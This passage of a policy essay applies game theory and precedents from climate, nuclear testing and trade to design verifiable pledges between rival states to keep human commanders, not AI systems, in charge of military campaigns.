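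One reason for the lack of interest may be that the extra ten points were worth too little to anyone else. In *Can conditional commitments break the climate change negotiations deadlock?* (2012), Underdal and colleagues estimated how an emission cut by one major actor would affect the others' costs. Any cut made it cheaper for the others to act, but apparently not by enough to change their policies significantly.

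In *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (2018), Helland, Hovi and Sælen report a laboratory experiment on conditional promises. One leader and three followers played a game in which each player's contribution benefited the whole group. The leader could promise to contribute if the followers did. Such a promise could raise contributions if it was credible and if keeping it made a substantial difference to the followers' welfare. Both factors had a significant effect only if the leader did not take a disproportionate share of the gains.

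If the same holds for armies, a conditional offer would work best from a state that leads in military AI. Other states would value its restraint, whereas an offer from a state that lagged behind would look like an attempt to slow the leaders down. The comparison with climate is loose, though, because meeting the EU's condition would have increased its restraint, while triggering a parity clause reduces a state's restraint. A country that ignored the EU's offer also gained no military advantage, as one that ignored an offer on military AI might.

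A pledge that depends on several rivals must also specify how many of them have to comply. In *Leading by Example Versus Leading by Conditional Commitment*, Hovi describes an experiment that compares a leader's promise tied to the followers' average contribution with one tied to their smallest contribution. The American law on nuclear tests resembles the second, since a test by any one foreign state lifts the ban. If each of five rivals independently has a 10 percent chance of an apparent breach in a year, a pledge that lapses when any one of them appears to breach has a 41 percent chance of lapsing that year. If it lapses only when three or more do, the chance is under 1 percent.

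### "I will if you will"

The European offer failed partly because everyone could wait for someone else to go first. Game theorists have studied a way to avoid this, in which each player's promise depends on the other's and both take effect together.

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved that when two players each have a finite number of options, the right set of conditional commitments can in principle make any feasible outcome an equilibrium, provided that each player gets at least as much as the other could hold them down to. Commitment is voluntary, and the players need to interact only once.

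Their example is a divorce in which each spouse may hire a lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. The payoffs are those of a prisoner's dilemma. Neither spouse can do better than to hire a flexible lawyer, so both do, and the two lawyers cooperate.

The military equivalent of the flexible lawyer is a matching pledge, under which a state keeps people in command if and only if its rival has made the same pledge. The table uses the payoffs from the earlier prisoner's dilemma.

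| | B makes the matching pledge | B keeps human command without a pledge | B delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A makes the matching pledge | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| A keeps human command without a pledge | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A delegates | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B makes the matching pledge, A gets 3 by making it too, and at most 1 otherwise. If B does anything else, A loses nothing by having made the pledge. Two matching pledges are therefore an equilibrium that keeps people in command on both sides. Mutual delegation is also an equilibrium, because a state gains nothing by being the only one to pledge. The governments would have to talk beforehand, and Kalai and colleagues think even non-binding talk would make two parties fairly likely to choose the same contract.

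The matching pledge depends on the rival's pledge rather than its conduct, which avoids circularity. If each state promised only to do whatever the other did, they could keep their promises by both showing restraint or by both delegating.

The result requires each side to be able to see the other's commitment. Suppose B signs the matching pledge but secretly plans to delegate, and A has a probability v of discovering the plan in time to respond by delegating too. B can expect 5(1 − v) + v, or 5 − 4v, from cheating and 3 from honesty, so B does better by cheating whenever v is below one half. Kalai and colleagues note that theorists disagree about commitments that nobody can observe, with some work suggesting that they cannot really change the outcome and other work that they can change it drastically under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

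The commitments must also be binding, because once A's pledge has committed it to human command, B would get 5 instead of 3 by dropping its own pledge at the last minute. The spouses' lawyers solve this problem because they follow their instructions and nobody can replace them halfway through. A government can change its instructions at any time, and its signature does not show how a headquarters will work in wartime.

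*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the theory to players who have private information and can commit to reveal it conditionally. Two general staffs might agree to open some planning records to each other at the same time. But the paper deals with computer agents that can inspect one another, and nobody can inspect a general staff as thoroughly.

### A slower way out

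If a state can't make its promise binding, it can at least make the promise slow to end:

> For three years, people will direct our campaigns. We may end this promise early only if we notify our rival of a suspected breach, allow 30 days for a reply, publish a finding with our evidence, and then wait another 90 days. We will decide in public whether to renew it.

A pledge can combine both forms by using a parity clause with a delay. The 1993 American moratorium on nuclear testing shared some of these features, since it had a renewal date and the president had promised to go to Congress before testing. The treaties on landmines and chemical weapons also require states to give notice before leaving.

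The delay allows time to disprove a mistaken accusation. If the chance of a false alarm is 5 percent each year, and the reply and the published finding expose 60 percent of false alarms, the pledge would last 50 years on average instead of 20, assuming that the government always renewed it. In peacetime the delay does little harm. With a yearly discount factor of 0.90, the threat to match a rival can deter a breach that takes up to about six and a half years to discover and answer, so another four months would rarely matter.

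A war could be over within four months, so drafters would be tempted to add an emergency exception. That exception could defeat the rule, as the Pentagon's waiver for "urgent military need" could. Publishing the evidence could expose the spy who supplied it, so an intelligence service might prefer a vague finding. Every renewal date also gives opponents of the pledge a chance to end it without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

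### A judge from outside

The states could take the decision about the trigger out of their own hands:

> Neither of us may treat the other as having broken this agreement unless at least four members of a five-person panel find that it has. Each of us will name two members, and we will choose the chair together.

A finding by four votes would need the support of at least one member named by the accused state, so a government looking for an excuse could not produce the finding alone. Other governments would give it much more weight than an accusation from a rival, and they might be more willing to join in sanctions.

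The closest precedent comes from trade. Under World Trade Organization rules, a government that wins a dispute still needs authorisation to retaliate, and arbitrators can limit the retaliation to the harm it has suffered. But the United States blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019, so a government that loses a case can avoid a final ruling by appealing. A state that feared a finding about its military command could just as easily prevent one by refusing to agree on a chair.

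Access to evidence would be even harder to arrange, because this panel would need to question serving officers and read live war plans, whereas trade arbitrators mostly read published laws and commercial figures. Kimball calls for independent audits of AI in nuclear operations. Similar audits for campaigns could begin in peacetime by checking whether headquarters keep records of the plans that commanders reject. Without such records, four members of a divided panel would almost never agree that a breach had occurred.

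### One unproven report, two pledges

Suppose A and B face each other across a strait. In May, a defector from B's army tells A that an AI system has directed B's eastern command since January, issuing orders that nobody reads first. Intercepted messages from an exercise are consistent with this, but a well-rehearsed human staff could also have produced them. A's analysts think the report is 60 percent likely to be true, and B denies it. If A and B were the United States and China, they could perhaps raise the matter through the channel described in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

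If A has promised never to delegate and has announced a substitute response, its commanders stay in charge, and A only has to decide how much else to do based on the evidence. At 60 percent confidence, it makes sense for A to disperse its headquarters and buy interceptors, since both would also be useful against a fast human staff. Sanctions would have to wait, because other countries are unlikely to join them on the word of one defector.

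Under the moratorium, A notifies B and waits 30 days. B has a strong reason to reply, since A may otherwise delegate in September. Suppose B lets a neutral general examine records of plans that its commanders rejected. If such records are twice as likely to exist when people are really in charge, A's estimate of the chance of a breach should fall from 60 to 43 percent, and A could no longer find that a breach was more likely than not. If B refuses, A learns little, because an honest government would also want to hide its war plans. A then publishes its finding and spends the next 90 days training its officers to hand over command, while B watches.

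| | Fixed pledge with a substitute response | Moratorium with a waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| After one month | A has begun to strengthen its defences | A has heard B's reply, or its silence |
| After four months | People still command A's forces | A may delegate if its finding stands |
| If the report is false | A has spent money it could have saved | B may clear itself, or a mistake may lead both to delegate |
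| If the report is true | B keeps its speed but faces better defences | A can begin to catch up |
| If war starts on day 40 | A's commanders fight with some of the new defences in place | A must fight under human command for 80 more days or break its promise |

The moratorium handles a false report well only if B is willing to show its records. The fixed pledge does less harm when the report is false, but it leaves A worse off when the report is true and AI command gives B a large advantage that defences can't offset.

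The moratorium would be hardest to keep if war broke out on day 40. A's government would already have said publicly that it believed B had cheated, and its officers would have started training with the software. A would very probably delegate to the software at once. It could reduce the temptation to do so by dispersing its headquarters and strengthening its defences during the waiting period, so that its commanders had something else to rely on.
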